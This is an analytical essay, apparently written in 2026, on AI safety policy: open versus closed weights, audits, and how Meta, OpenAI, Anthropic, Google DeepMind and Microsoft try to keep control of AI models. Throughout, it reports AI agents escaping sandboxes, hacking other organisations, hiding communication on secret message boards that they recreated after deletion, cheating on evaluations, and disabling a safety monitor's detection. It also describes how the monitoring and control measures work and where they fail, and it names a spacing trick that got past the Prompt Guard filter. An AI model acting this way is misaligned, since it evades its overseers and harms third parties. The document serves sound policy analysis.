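A company can also let people study a model privately. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested Anthropic's own audits this way in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026). They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data, and added two harmless versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations. One researcher, who didn't know which models were which, had two hours to judge the five models and classified them all correctly.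 The automated auditor alone had flagged only one of the three saboteurs.

This was an easy test, because nobody had trained the sabotaging models to hide. In one conversation, a model stopped a safety monitor from crashing by turning off all its detection. The experiment shows that an audit can find serious flaws without a public release, and this one did so by studying behaviour rather than weights. But the auditor worked for Anthropic, so the experiment doesn't show that outsiders would get the same access or that the company would publish bad news.

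A company could in principle give vetted outsiders more than the public gets from an open release, by sharing both the weights and the training data and letting them run the model in any format. AISI says that some safety research, including part of its own, needs weights, but a government institute can negotiate for them privately.

Vetting would probably reduce the variety of people who run these experiments. Someone posting as inneratom-ai tested 23 models within weeks of a controversial essay without asking anyone's permission, and few companies would likely have approved an application to do that.

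Much of the research on open models doesn't need the most powerful ones, though. AuditBench and the sandbagging game both used Llama 3.3, which was well behind the frontier by then. Openly releasing models without dangerous abilities would preserve a lot of this work, and vetted researchers could examine the strongest models before anyone decided whether to publish them. For a hidden goal, the timing of the audit matters more than the number of auditors, because a team that finds the goal too late to stop the release can only warn the people who already have copies.

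## What Meta's releases and the incidents of 2026 show

In July 2024 anyone could download the strongest language model Meta had released. By October 2026 outsiders could again download a strong Meta model, but Meta was keeping the weights of its best one private.

### From Llama to Muse Wonder

Meta released the first Llama model in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. Somebody posted them online about a week later, and Meta could not get them back. Meta released Llama 2 to the public that summer and kept publishing the weights of its main models through Llama 4 in April 2025, although it held back the largest version, Behemoth.

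Griffin and Wagner (2026) write in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* that the Llama models "ultimately underwhelmed Silicon Valley". Meta then turned to models it could keep proprietary and charge for, and at first offered its new Muse Spark models only through its own services.

Meta partly reversed course on 10 August 2026, when it published the weights of Muse Glimmer. Glimmer has 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). Davison reports that it can run on a home computer with a single consumer graphics chip. Axios reports that Meta promised the same day to publish the weights of a version of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks".

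Meta kept that promise a little over nine weeks later, on 15 October, when it released Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's announcement, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), identifies the model as version 1.2, which people can retrain using PyTorch's software tools. Meta says the model has 816 billion parameters, about 27 times as many as Glimmer.

By the time Meta released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 on 15 October, it had already announced two newer models. Customers had been able to use version 1.3 since 2 September, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026). On 12 October, Meta announced Muse Wonder, its most capable model so far, but did not publish the weights.

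| Date | Meta's strongest announced model | What outsiders could download |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.1 |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Behemoth (preview) | Smaller versions of Llama 4 |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Llama models and Muse Glimmer |
| 2 September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Llama models and Muse Glimmer |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Muse Spark 1.2 |

Customers first got Muse Spark 1.2 on 5 August, so outside inspectors started only about ten weeks after them. Much of what inspectors learn about version 1.2 probably applies to version 1.3, though it may apply less to Muse Wonder. Meta also gave the open version extra safety training, so inspectors are examining a slightly different model from the one customers had been using.

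Axios quotes Zuckerberg's warning that any policy slowing American model releases "even by a month" could add significant risk. Meta took two months to release this model's weights, but customers lost little because they already had the hosted version. If the extra safety training took up part of that time, the delay was probably worth it.

Meta's order of publication is harder to defend. It tested Muse Spark Open under its own safety framework, found that the model met the thresholds for release, and published detailed results with the weights, with the full evaluation report to follow. This order would matter little for a hosted model, which the company could withdraw if a reader of the report found a serious mistake, but open weights can't be withdrawn, so the report needs to come first.

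Meta was more cautious with Muse Spark 1.3, a model it hosts. It held back the most powerful reasoning mode until it had finished additional safety testing. A company can't release open weights in stages like this, because anyone who has the weights can use all of the model's capabilities.

Axios reports that Meta's independent board will have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each release meets them. The board may become a useful check, but how useful depends on whether it would ever stop a release that Zuckerberg wanted.

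### What outsiders found and what Meta fixed

The best example in Zuckerberg's favor is Prompt Guard, a small open model that Meta released alongside Llama 3.1 to detect text that tries to override a language model's instructions. Within about a week, Aman Priyanshu of the security company Robust Intelligence had compared its weights with those of the Microsoft model Meta had fine-tuned. The fine-tuning had barely changed how the model represented single letters, and Priyanshu found that an attacker could usually get past Prompt Guard by putting spaces between the letters of the text. In April 2025, Meta published a second version that splits up text in a way designed to resist this trick.

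This case largely supports Zuckerberg's many-eyes argument, because finding the flaw depended on having the weights. But Meta took nine months to produce the better version, and anyone still running the old one still has the flaw.

Meta repaired a flaw in ordinary code much faster. In September 2024 the security company Oligo reported a flaw in Llama Stack, software for building applications on Llama, that could let an attacker run commands on a developer's server. Meta fixed it in under two weeks by changing how the program reads incoming data.

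Meta's approach has no comparable fix for the cheap removal of safety training, because the freedom to change the weights is one of the main attractions of an open model. According to PyTorch, Muse Spark Open came with support for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A hospital can use these tools to adapt the model, but someone else can use them to remove its refusals.

Priyanshu and Oligo looked for ways an attacker could make a program misbehave, not for goals the model itself concealed. Auditors have looked for such goals in Llama 3.3, but in those cases researchers had planted the flaws themselves, and the auditors still often missed them.

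### Two cases from open-source software

Heartbleed, the OpenSSL flaw of 2014, is the standard counterexample to Zuckerberg's claim that open-source software has been more secure. The code was public, but hardly anyone had the job of reading it. OpenSSL had one full-time programmer and about $2,000 a year in donations. After the flaw was discovered, a group of technology companies including Facebook contributed several million dollars to similarly neglected projects.

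Publishing OpenSSL's code was not enough, and somebody had to pay people to read it. This may be less of a problem for popular AI models, which attract far more researchers than OpenSSL did.

The xz case of 2024 went better. Somebody using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years earning the trust of the maintainer of xz Utils, a compression program included in many Linux systems, and then added a back door that could have let the attacker into a great many servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logging in to a test machine took about half a second longer than it should and traced the delay to xz. He published his findings about five weeks after the first infected version came out, before it had reached most stable Linux systems.

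The xz backdoor is a closer parallel to a hidden goal than Heartbleed is, because the attacker designed the code to look innocent. Freund first noticed an odd delay, and people can notice odd behaviour in a model too. But he could then trace the delay to particular instructions and show everyone what they did, which a researcher often can't do with a language model's weights.

The attacker had also put part of the back door only in the finished package, not in the public code. Open weights are like that package because people get the product of training without everything that went into it. Griffin and Wagner note that this is true of Muse Glimmer.

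On the whole, the software record supports a weaker claim than Zuckerberg's. Openness gives outsiders a chance to catch flaws that the owners missed, and it works best when someone is looking for flaws and can trace them to their causes.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on models whose weights OpenAI had kept private. METR's count of the agents indicates the episode's scale, but other details are better evidence of how much control OpenAI had.

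An agent reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Platformer reports that OpenAI caught the agents using secret message boards and deleted the boards, but the agents recreated them. OpenAI has said that on 19 July five agents built on the work of others to run commands on its research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that account in his newsletter in November.

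The most worrying of these details is that the agents recreated the message boards after OpenAI deleted them, because it means the correction did not last. But deleting a message board is a mild measure. The attack wound down as the agents' runs ended, which would not have happened if the agents had been able to keep themselves running.

Zuckerberg has said that open models helped in the response to the break-in. This is plausible, since a company under attack can run an open model on its own machines immediately, without asking a rival for permission or sending it confidential records. If he is right, that is a good reason to want capable open models, but using them for defence does not make the attacking agents easier to control.

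### A Meta model breaks into another company

Meta disclosed an incident of its own on 5 August 2026. Irregular, an independent company that tests the hacking skills of Meta's models, had misconfigured a test and given one of the models access to the internet. The model "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service", Meta said. The Information reported that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had breached an unidentified company's systems and altered its internal environment.

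The breach by Meta's model was the third time in recent weeks that an AI model had broken into another organisation, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Anthropic had reviewed its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure and found that its Claude models had hacked three organisations. Irregular told Reuters that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had reported, and denied that there had been a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action".

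*Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who promised a "full retrospective" once the company had all the facts. In its statements that week, Meta blamed Irregular's configuration and announced no changes to its own practices. Irregular said it had no open issues and was writing a white paper on how to run such tests safely.

The misconfiguration was Irregular's mistake, but Meta could have been monitoring the test. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, told Osmonbekov that she was "taken aback" by how long the laboratories took to detect the behaviour and that they had not monitored the models in real time. Her criticism of the three companies is especially practical because it holds whatever the models' goals were.

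Meta has had trouble with its own barriers too. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) describes a flaw in Muse, Meta's personal agent, that could have let a user reach sensitive internal databases. A VM, or virtual machine, is a simulated computer that isolates a program from the rest of the real computer, and sandboxes often depend on VMs. No model misbehaved, and Meta could repair the flaw for every user at once because it hosts the product.

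### Leaky sandboxes or early loss of control

LeCun told Forlini in October that the rogue-agent incidents were "totally preventable". He blamed poor human oversight and bad system design, and said many AI laboratories lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. He has some support from Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who called the Hugging Face attack the "responsibility of OpenAI management", and from an OpenAI safety researcher who had complained that same week about the laboratories' grasp of security.

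People who fear loss of control can agree with all of this. If an AI system escapes control because a company built poor safeguards, the company is to blame, but other people still have to deal with the system. LeCun's account is reassuring only if companies can build safeguards that work.

A checklist or an automatic alarm can probably prevent a repeat of Meta's incident, in which a tester left a connection open. The OpenAI case is different because the agent got out through a flaw nobody knew about. Most large programs contain such flaws, so nearly every sandbox has them too, and models that are better at hacking will find more of them.

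LeCun has cited sandboxes as a reason not to worry. Fortune's *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers preposterous* (2023) quotes him as confident that people "are not stupid enough" to give great power to systems they had not thoroughly tested in sandboxes and virtual environments. Companies did test these systems first, as he had predicted, but the break-ins happened during those tests. He can reply that nobody had given the systems great power and that sandboxes will improve. Still, in 2023 he assumed a competence that he now says many laboratories lack.

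Casey Newton took the opposite view in Platformer, writing that whether people can control AI systems "is no longer a theoretical question". Platformer reports that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had already signed a statement in July asking the US government for a framework to slow the pace of development. One of them was Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research.

The critics' case is strongest for the Hugging Face incident, where hundreds of agents worked together on something they recognised as outside their task. It is weaker for Meta's model, which was taking a test of its hacking skills and may have treated the other company's service as another target in the test. If so, LeCun's remark that the agents did exactly what people had asked is close to the truth. Mistaking a real service for part of a test is dangerous, but it is not evidence that the model had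 a goal its operators did not intend.

Zuckerberg published his essay on the balance of power five days after Meta's disclosure. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) quotes his warning that everyone else will be worse off if a few people, companies or governments, or "AI itself", control superintelligence. So he counts loss of control as a danger, but as one more form of concentrated power.

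### Whether either remedy would have helped

An open release could not have let outsiders inspect OpenAI's agents, because the company was still testing the models internally. Even a laboratory that publishes everything has to test a model before it publishes the weights. Open weights could have helped only indirectly, through earlier models. If those had been open, independent researchers might have shown that agents facing an impossible task tend to cheat, and OpenAI might have designed the test differently.

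Meta's incident is harder to reconcile with the many-eyes argument, because one of the outside testers, Irregular, let the model out by mistake. Anyone who tests a model that can hack has to configure a sandbox correctly. If one tester in a hundred gets this wrong, 500 testers would produce about five accidents, although they would also find more flaws than Irregular could alone. A few careful testers may be safer for models with strong hacking skills, while a crowd is fine for something like Prompt Guard.

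The balance-of-power argument is stronger here. If Irregular is right that the attack by Meta's model was not sophisticated, a modest open model might have found the breached company's vulnerability first. If companies used open models to find and fix such vulnerabilities, agents that escaped control would do less damage by hacking. But companies would have to do this before an attack, and it would not make the agents more likely to follow instructions.

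The companies and their testers ran these models on machines they controlled, so they could stop the runs and examine the records afterwards. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing old tests. If a downloaded copy of Muse Spark Open behaved the same way, Meta could not shut it down and might never hear about it. After the Hugging Face attack, Congressman Ted Lieu argued for the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would require companies to be able to shut down misbehaving models. He pointed out that the models hacking other companies were closed, which is a fair reply to anyone who blames open weights for these break-ins. But a company cannot meet that requirement for copies it does not run.

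Open models do not seem to behave better in a similar position. Moonshot's open Kimi K3 also escaped from a sandbox. Yet US policy is looser for open models. Claims Journal reports that the Trump administration told developers it would leave open-weight models, such as Llama, out of its planned voluntary safety tests.

LeCun's design might have done more to prevent the Hugging Face attack. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, which is the information a guardrail needs, but they had no mechanism that used it to stop them. A planner with a hard constraint against entering other people's systems would have rejected the attack before starting it, provided its world model identified the attack as clearly as the agents did.

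The message boards would have been harder to prevent, because exchanging notes looks harmless and a designer writing guardrails for a hacking test would probably not have thought to forbid it. The robot with the off switch got around its guardrail in the same way, by choosing a method nobody had listed. The designer could forbid all communication between agents, but would then have to remove that rule for any job that needs teamwork.

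A guardrail might also have failed in Meta's case. A machine taking a hacking test must be allowed to break into something, so the guardrail has to distinguish permitted targets from real companies. If the machine treated everything it could reach as part of the test, it would predict no violation and go ahead. Giving it a fixed list of permitted addresses and blocking everything else would probably have worked. But a firewall outside the machine does the same for a language model, and a correctly configured one would have been enough for Irregular's test.

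## How other laboratories' remedies differ

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft try to keep control of AI by training models to behave, testing and monitoring them, and keeping the weights of the strongest ones on machines they control. They do not rely on a new architecture or wide distribution. Meta's written safety policy is closer to this approach than to Zuckerberg's essay.

### OpenAI's barriers and its two pauses

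OpenAI twice stopped part of its work after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first pause, in August. The company halted reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It did so partly because of the attack and partly because of early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in OpenAI's safety policy. With the right tools, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached it.

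OpenAI's second pause followed a smaller escape. On 20 September an agent in training exploited a misconfigured address-lookup service and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause and added two independent barriers.

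The monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. In August OpenAI had said that it expected its teams to pause an activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. If this alert was top-priority, they missed that deadline by about two hours.

OpenAI also has a central switch, the Control Room, which halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the machinery that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. But in September the delay came before anyone gave the order, which a faster switch doesn't fix. More usefully, the system now stops a job automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet.

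OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, its policy statement of 18 November, describes four layers of protection: training the model to behave as intended, sandboxes, safeguards that block dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. OpenAI doesn't yet trust training alone to prevent harm, 日本時事新聞 reports, so during research it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring and keeps frontier training off the internet. Once employees start using a model for work, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code, so OpenAI depends much more on the model's trained behaviour. OpenAI tests that behaviour before giving the model this access, but the tests have to be good, because the model also gains access to the systems meant to contain its successors.

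OpenAI's monitoring starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which read the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. It also concedes that its earlier monitoring did not cover all training runs in which models used tools. Even full coverage would leave a weakness. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned that a model's written reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives.

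OpenAI also wants structured safety documents before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this an aspiration, because each new level of ability makes a model behave in complex new ways that are hard to argue about in advance. LeCun likes to compare AI with jet engines, but he tends to leave out that engine makers have to show regulators an engine is safe before it carries passengers. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make a case that rigorous for its models.

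Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which it is now rewriting, the company's leaders hold most of the power to decide. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Anthropic did not join OpenAI's August pause. According to The Next Web, it pointed to a 186-page risk report and argued that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. That condition is demanding, since Anthropic had recently found that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests.

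Anthropic also controls who gets its strongest models. It first offered Mythos, a model that is exceptionally good at hacking, to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Dario Amodei fears both that people will lose control of AI and that an autocrat will seize power over it, according to Platformer's summary of his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology". Controlling access to models might reduce both dangers.

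Zuckerberg shares the second fear but draws the opposite conclusion about access. He thinks the most dangerous course is for leading laboratories to keep the powerful models they train to themselves, however responsible their reasons sound, because nothing could then check those models. He has a point about who decides, since a private company is handing out power when Anthropic chooses which organisations may use a powerful hacking tool. But Meta's essay also suggests giving the US government a period of advantage with new systems in some cases, so Zuckerberg accepts restricted access too. The disagreement is over how long the restrictions should last and who should have access during that time.

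Keeping models in custody works only while the company knows where they are. In October Anthropic warned that AI models could begin to copy themselves "within months", most likely onto household devices such as smart ovens and televisions. *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that such devices cannot be shut off from a central point. If a closed model copied itself this way, a Control Room would not help, and its developer would be in much the same position as Meta is with a downloaded copy of Muse Spark Open.

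Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in its September 2025 version, addresses the risk that a misaligned model, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut it down. The company looks for signs that a model understands its own situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, to undermine human control. Its first defence is automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning. Google DeepMind calls this part of the framework exploratory and accepts that it will need other defences once models can reason in ways people can't follow. The company treats instrumental convergence as something to test for, whereas LeCun expects good design to keep it from becoming a problem.

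Microsoft's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* comes closest to LeCun in its requirements for a model. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. The second requirement applies well to the July attack, in which some of OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks and looked for a way around them. LeCun would hard-wire "submission to humans", while Microsoft plans to use its code to guide model development from 2027. Microsoft has not yet trained any model on the draft, so nobody knows how reliably a model would follow it.

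### What Meta has put in writing

Meta's first policy of this kind, the Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, followed commitments it had signed in May 2024, as Meta explains in version 1.1. In April 2026 Meta announced a successor, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which has a new section on loss of control alongside those on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. It defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer steer, change, confine or switch off AI systems powerful enough to matter in the real world, and have no practical way to regain control.

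Meta uses the framework to look for two early failures that it thinks many routes to disaster would have to pass through, rather than trying to list the disasters themselves.

The first failure is that Meta can no longer judge whether a model is safe before using it. This could happen because new abilities appear faster than the company can test them, or because a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them. The second is that Meta can no longer monitor a model in use, because the model disables its monitors or learns to look harmless to them. The auditing games with Llama 3.3 suggest that the first failure is plausible, since auditors who knew that some models might be hiding their abilities still picked the wrong ones.

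In a footnote, Meta assumes that once people have lost control of a system, catastrophic harm will eventually follow, because it isn't realistic to expect the system to keep performing as intended forever. This is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's essay, where he writes that letting an AI system direct its own goals "is not inherently harmful by itself", even if many people don't share those goals, as long as the balance of power favours people. The framework doesn't rely on other agents to keep a runaway system in check.

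Meta's methods also resemble those of its rivals. It promises to publish a description of how each frontier model should behave, including that it should accept shutdown and not seek power by coercion, and then to test whether the model behaves that way. LeCun's complaint about language models applies in full here, because Meta is relying on training to produce this behaviour, and training may fail to do so.

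The framework has three risk levels. A model rated "moderate or lower" could not contribute substantially to any of the catastrophes Meta has described. Releasing a model rated "high" could, so Meta will deploy it only with safeguards that bring the risk down. Even continuing to develop a model rated "critical" could contribute to a catastrophe, so Meta will continue only if it can keep the risk within acceptable levels. So despite Zuckerberg's opposition to slowing down, Meta has a written condition under which it would stop developing a model.

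At the critical level, Meta weakens this by promising to protect the weights from theft and tampering only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The promise for high-risk models has no such qualification, although one would expect the stricter wording for the more dangerous model.

Meta's rules for open release are stricter than Zuckerberg's rhetoric suggests. Meta tests a closed model's safeguards against people who can only send it requests. If it plans to publish the weights, it also has to consider people who retrain the model. Researchers have repeatedly stripped trained refusals from open models at little cost, so a high-risk model that depends on refusals should fail this test. If applied honestly, the framework would keep Meta's most dangerous models closed. Forlini notes that the testing company Vals ranked Muse Wonder first on cybersecurity tasks, and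 Meta did not release that model's weights in October. Whatever Meta's reason, Anthropic or OpenAI would have made the same decision.

Under the framework, the chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk approves each deployment. In August, Zuckerberg added a check by giving Meta's independent directors power over the safety criteria for releases. He wrote that neither he nor anyone else should decide alone how superintelligence is deployed, and urged other companies to adopt something similar. He acknowledges that Meta is a founder-controlled company, which makes it harder for directors to defy him.

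The board's role has a second gap. According to the framework, loss of control may be about as likely when a company uses a model internally as when it releases one. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations during tests, and a board that reviews only releases would have had no say in either case.

### Four questions compared

The table compares LeCun's and Zuckerberg's positions with the companies' written policies and public statements.

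| | Danger named | What should prevent it | Who can stop a model | What would slow the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Badly chosen objectives; he dismisses a takeover | Guardrails built into the machine | Its designers, if it submits to them | He opposes a slowdown |
| Zuckerberg's essay | One system or owner dominating | Many competing agents that serve their users | Nobody, once people hold the weights | Signs of harmful behaviour |
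| Meta's framework | Losing the ability to test or monitor AI | Tests, safeguards and monitoring | Chief AI officer or risk director; the board reviews releases | A critical risk that Meta can't reduce |
| OpenAI | Models that escape, deceive or attack | Sandboxes, monitoring and training | Its leaders, with a board committee overseeing | A breach, or ability that outruns its safeguards |
| Anthropic | Loss of control; seizure of power | Safeguards, risk reports and restricted release | The company, for models it hosts | Failure of its safeguards |
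| Google DeepMind | Models that resist direction or shutdown | Monitoring of reasoning and safety reviews | The company, for models it hosts | A review that finds the risk too high |
| Microsoft | Models that escape human control | A code that ranks control first | Any authorised person | The draft concerns the models' conduct |

The remedies differ most clearly in what people have to trust. LeCun asks them to trust the design of the machine, while Zuckerberg asks them to trust the outcome of a contest among many machines and their users. Under most of the other policies, people have to trust the developer to recognise a dangerous model and then act, even if that disrupts its own schedule. The large practical advantage of this last approach is that companies can use it on the models they have now. Its weakness is that the developer gets little outside warning if it makes a mistake.

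Some of the companies' stated aims are similar, despite their quarrels. In *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Zuckerberg wants people to direct the significant majority of the world's machine intelligence. Both proposals are about the ratio between human power and machine power. Zuckerberg would increase human power by giving everyone more AI, and OpenAI would also limit machine power.

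### Whether anyone will slow down

OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories signed a joint letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) calls "pacing" the more anodyne term and points out that both companies are delaying some releases but neither is stopping. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the laboratories should act together, with governments changing the incentives and helping to monitor compliance. It leaves concrete proposals for a later paper.

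Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown again in October. Forlini describes this as a weakest-link problem, in which one company's refusal could undo everyone else's restraint. Zuckerberg also gives the other companies a reason to hurry when he writes in Meta's essay that even a two-month lead in AI is "incredibly valuable". A company that halted for two weeks would lose about a quarter of such a lead.

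Restraint can still reduce the risk when one laboratory refuses to take part. Suppose, using invented numbers, that four laboratories each have an independent 10% chance of a serious accident in a given year. The chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. If three of them halve their own risk by taking more care, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9 × 0.95³, or about 23%, which is a worthwhile reduction. The weakest-link argument is more convincing about later effects, since the careful laboratories may abandon their restraint if the fourth takes their customers.

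### Disagreement inside the companies

In July, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed a statement asking the US government for ways to govern and oversee AI development and a framework for slowing it. Dawn Song of Meta was one of the signatories. Meta's chief executive has since dismissed the idea, so "Meta's view" of the danger is the view of the person who controls the company. Casey Newton of Platformer thinks the case for caution makes more sense to people the further they are from top management.

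The statement doesn't show what most employees think, because people who disagree had nothing to sign. But it is better evidence than an executive's essay in one respect, because many of the employees who signed presumably own shares in companies that would earn less, at least for a while, if development slowed.

OpenAI's leaders, Altman and Brockman, also disagree with each other about the risks and the safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026), although Altman told the New York Times in November that they both think handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea". He had earlier told the newsletter Sources that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, the month of the Hugging Face attack.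 OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

### Whether each remedy suits its owner's business

Zuckerberg's essay serves Meta's interests, as its critics have said. It argues that the world becomes safe once billions of people have a personal agent, and Meta sells personal agents. The company plans $145 billion of capital spending in 2026, about twice the 2025 figure, and hopes to earn some of it back from subscriptions to its Muse agent at $20 or $100 a month. Platformer adds that Meta has created four political action committees to fight state regulation of AI and planned to spend $65 million in 2026.

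The other laboratories can also be accused of proposing remedies that suit their business. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, and their remedy is to keep strong models closed. Both are heading for stock market listings, where a long risk report may reassure investors as well as the public. Elaborate reviews and constant monitoring are also easier for a company of Google's size than for a new competitor. Microsoft sells software to organisations that want to control it. LeCun's start-up gains if people come to believe that language models can't be made safe.

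Everyone has a motive, so we can't judge who is right by motive. A more useful test is whether someone held the view before benefiting from it and keeps to it when it works against their interests.

LeCun does well on the first question. He published his design in 2022, while working for a company that was about to invest heavily in language models. In 2015, long before OpenAI had a product to protect, Altman called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Zuckerberg does worse, because Meta's openness has tended to follow its competitive position, moving from the open Llama models to the closed Muse models and back to open releases.

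OpenAI made the largest sacrifices for safety in 2026. It halted valuable work twice and accepted monitoring that uses about a fifth as much computing as the work it monitors. But it did so after an embarrassing attack on another company, and might have had to do much of it anyway. Anthropic gave up some early sales by restricting Mythos. Meta made a smaller sacrifice of the same kind by holding back the most powerful mode of Muse Spark 1.3 until it had finished testing.

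Outside auditors could reduce the need to guess at motives. Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). This implements a voluntary accord that the White House announced in September, so on paper Meta accepts the same checks as its rivals. But the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors to check them.
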